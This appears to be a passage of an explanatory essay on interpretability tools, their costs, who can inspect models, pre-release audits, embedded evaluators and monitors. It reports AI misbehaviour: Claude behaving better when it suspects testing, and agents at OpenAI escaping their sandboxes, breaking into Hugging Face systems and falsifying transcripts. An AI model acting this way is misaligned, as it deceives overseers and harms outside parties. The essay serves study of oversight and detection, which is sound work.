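Some of the cost comes only once. Suppose that building a tool, such as a set of sparse autoencoders, costs *T*, and that each investigation with it costs *c*. Over *n* investigations, the average cost is

*T* / *n* + *c*

If an inspection tool costs *T*, each investigation with it costs *c*, and finding a weakness by attack costs a larger amount *A*, inspection becomes cheaper once the number of investigations, *n*, exceeds *T* / (*A* − *c*). For example, a tool that costs as much as 100 attacks would break even after 200 investigations if each one cost half as much as an attack. This assumes that an investigation finds as much as an attack does, which few of the experiments so far support.

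Concept probes have almost no *T* because a researcher can fit one in minutes, but every new concept needs newly labeled examples. Sparse autoencoders need no labels but take far more compute to train. The best public figures come from Gemma Scope, a free collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 language models. To build it, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B took, not counting the compute used to run the larger model that Gemma learned from. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, enough to fill some 22,500 one-terabyte drives.

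Activations take up a lot of space because a model produces thousands of them for every token at every layer. At 4,000 activations per token and two bytes each, the activations from a single point in the network fill 80 terabytes over 10 billion tokens.

The 15% covered more than 2,000 autoencoders, so each one took on average less than 0.01% of the compute used to train the model. Someone who already knows which layer matters therefore needs very little compute, but anyone looking for an unknown weakness would want the whole set because they don't know which layer to examine.

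Following a computation through several layers costs more again. In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues describe tools for the newer Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. These include cross-layer transcoders, which let a feature found at one layer contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. A model with *L* layers then has

*L*(*L* + 1) / 2

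pairs to connect, or 210 for 20 layers and 1,830 for 60. McDougall and colleagues used software that skips inactive features, so the computation grows roughly in line with the number of layers, but the number of weights still grows with its square. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. For all five sizes, they trained a cheaper tool that links four chosen layers.

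A developer who releases a new version of a model can adapt the autoencoders trained on an earlier version instead of training new ones from scratch. McDougall and colleagues did this for the chat versions of Gemma 3, adjusting the original versions' autoencoders on conversations, which sped up the training.

McDougall and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality, and that small autoencoders completely miss some features that wider ones capture. A developer could therefore pay for a full set of autoencoders and still not know whether it covers a rare weakness.

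*c* also includes the labour of interpretation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". Working through 1,000 prompts would take one person about a year at two hours per graph, the upper figure given for Claude 3.5 Haiku, not counting any checking.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that researchers can read most neurons directly, in models with up to trillions of parameters, without training a second network to untangle them. That would make most of *T* unnecessary. The essay returns to InceptionV1, the image classifier in the activation-atlas study, and reports that almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. With a better architecture, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata, who works for Goodfire, a company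 that sells interpretability tools, calls the claim a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, the main expense would be describing the neurons and working out which ones matter.

### Who can look inside

The developer of a closed model has its weights, training data and checkpoints (copies saved during training), while an attacker normally has only its answers. If inspection worked well, it would give the developer a head start that no outsider could match and time to repair the model before release.

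An attacker can run the same inspection on an open model as anyone else, and the developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded. Free tools such as Gemma Scope also reduce *T* to zero for anyone who uses them, including attackers. McDougall and colleagues hope researchers will use their release to find new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Barez and colleagues list malicious use among the risks of interpretability.

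Keeping the weights private gives less protection when a related model is open. The badly trained tokens that Land and Bartolo found in open models also caused failures in OpenAI's closed models with the same vocabulary. In Go, the opponent trained against KataGo rarely beat Leela Zero, but a person who understood the opponent's strategy could.

Such transfer mostly helps attackers, who need only one weakness that works. A developer can test its own model for the known weaknesses of open models, but a clean result doesn't rule out weaknesses that the open models don't share.

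Outside researchers are in the weakest position because, although they can inspect open models freely, they depend on developers for access to the strongest closed ones. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR got all of this through OpenAI's ordinary programming interface, and the list of what it received doesn't include activations. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the published report.

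A chain of thought reveals more than an answer does, but the model writes both and can leave things out. A blind spot may not appear in the chain of thought at all, because a model that misjudges a situation will probably reason confidently to the wrong conclusion.

### What developers learned from internals before release

The clearest results are about whether a model detects that it is being tested, which developers call evaluation awareness. This matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in normal use.

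In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, cited one such case as an influence on the team's thinking. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour in 2025, the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic then used steering to suppress the internal signs of this suspicion, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The model's remarks had already revealed the problem, but its internals made it possible to estimate how far the suspicion had improved the test results, which would have been difficult without access to them.

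With Claude Opus 4.6, the internals contributed more. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that Anthropic used in its audit before releasing the model. The tool consists of two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser *V*, learns to turn a list of activations *h* into a written description. The other, the reconstructor *R*, learns to turn the description back into activations. Reinforcement learning trains them together to reduce

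average of ‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

The reconstructor receives only the text description, so the description has to carry information about the activations. The formula doesn't require it to be readable or true, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they studied.

In the audit, these descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but gave no sign of this in its answers or written reasoning. The team checked these cases with other methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. A tester without the tool could also have made a scenario look less artificial to see whether Claude acted differently, but would have needed a reason to suspect that scenario.

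This audit is the best evidence that reading a model's internals before release can reveal something developers had not seen in its behaviour. It still falls short of predicting a blind spot, because it showed that some of Claude's good results might be misleading but did not identify a class of inputs on which Claude would fail.

The tool also takes a lot of compute to use. Both halves are as large as the model, and the verbaliser writes a passage for every position it describes. If each passage is 100 tokens long, describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript requires generating a million tokens, so auditors have to choose which positions to describe.

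Pre-release tests can miss serious failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. The company then used these failures, which the tests or an inspection should have found beforehand, to design new tests.

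An incident in July 2026 shows that a model's internals may contribute little when nobody has arranged to read them. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written.

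The agents had looked for ways to falsify or delete those transcripts, and METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the ones it evaluated. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability. Their absence doesn't prove that reading the activations would have helped. Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's view that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting as agents over long stretches of reasoning.

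### The assessors OpenAI admitted

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Outside evaluators would need to work inside the company with the same access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September 2026.

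In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four organisations. The table lists their assignments, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes most of them at length.

| Assessor | Assignment | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records |
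| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts |

By early December 2026, none of them had published results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot for a team of six. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes six weeks of work starting in early December and a fuller assessment that the two organisations intend to begin in early 2027.

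NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests for access OpenAI turned down. But OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce also isn't allowed to publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, although the board committee that oversees safety there would learn of any weakness Transluce found in them.

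Only Goodfire's assignment centres on internals. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it. Mowshowitz adds that the price under consideration was reportedly more than five billion dollars and that Goodfire declined. Of the assessors, Goodfire therefore has both the best view of the internals of OpenAI's models and the closest business ties to the company, though these ties don't make its work less useful for repairing models.

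### From complete explanations to monitors

The two best-known interpretability teams at AI companies have given up complete explanation as their main goal. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. The autoencoders were worse than ordinary linear probes, which cost far less, at recognising harmful requests that differed from the training examples.

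In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now picks problems that matter for safety and measures its progress on tasks with a clear result. The team still used its older tools, as several of the same people built Gemma Scope 2. In presenting that work, McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited about designing new kinds of autoencoder than about using them, for instance to debug strange behaviour. They also ask for tasks on which autoencoders can compete against simple baselines.

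Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases monitors on such translation, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

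Another reason for urgency, according to Lindsey, is that monitors that read only text will miss more as models write down less of their thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes monitoring as a way to detect mistakes or unauthorised actions and then trigger a safeguard or a human review. Unlike an inspection that predicts failures, a monitor can work without anyone knowing in advance which input will cause trouble, as long as it detects the trouble early enough for someone to step in. OpenAI's current monitor, which reads the chain of thought, wasn't running when the agents reached Hugging Face, but OpenAI says the monitor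 would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier.

Monitors that read activations can require little compute. A model with 27 billion weights performs roughly 27 billion multiplications per token, while a linear probe on 5,000 activations adds 5,000. Translating activations into text takes much more compute, so a developer might run a probe on everything and translate only what the probe flags.

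A monitor would probably find little signal of a blind spot like KataGo's, since the engine's predicted chance of winning usually stayed high until the game could no longer be saved. By contrast, a model that deceives its users or suspects it is being tested probably represents this in its activations. The laboratories' new priorities mostly concern failures of the second kind, so even rapid progress on them might do little to help find blind spots.

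Some researchers still aim to predict failures. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the plan of the Alignment Research Center, which also produced Wu and Hilton's work on rare outputs. Researchers would watch a model's training and record structure as it forms. They would use that structure to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically on a given range of inputs, then train the model to lower that estimate, as Wu and Hilton suggested. Winer describes these steps as a hope, and the centre is still working on the estimators they need.

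### Research agents on both sides

AI agents can already do much of the work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern". People give it well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days.

Cheaper labour should help inspection more than it helps attacks like the one on KataGo. That attack used thousands of GPU-days to play games, which faster researchers would not speed up. Tracing a circuit takes a lot of expert attention but comparatively little compute once the tool exists. However, agents might also invent attacks that need less compute, and attacks on language models often need little more than good prompts, which agents write well.

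Agents have started doing the work of reading a model's internals. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used them to write descriptions of a language model's neurons, then tested whether the descriptions predicted when each neuron would respond. One neuron that normally responds to Colorado also has a rare second role involving tornadoes. A description based on the neuron's usual activity could score well and still leave out the tornadoes, and blind spots lie in rare cases like this. An agent can study thousands of neurons closely enough to notice these exceptions, which would be too much work for a person.

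Evidence is mixed on whether agents search better with black-box or white-box tools. In AuditBench, an agent found more planted flaws with black-box prompting tools than with white-box ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with natural language autoencoders beat the baselines at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. The experiments used different models and tools, so their results don't contradict each other. The autoencoders' written descriptions may suit a language model better than a list of numbered features, which the AuditBench agent often failed to follow up. Both experiments measured only success, so neither shows which kind of search finds more for the same money.

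Agents will also produce more suspicions than people can review. The agents can check the easy ones themselves, but checking still takes a lot of work when the right answer is in doubt, no matter how easily agents can produce suspicions. Attackers can drop the doubtful ones. The developer has the advantage of time, because it can run agents on checkpoints weeks or months before anyone outside can query the finished model.
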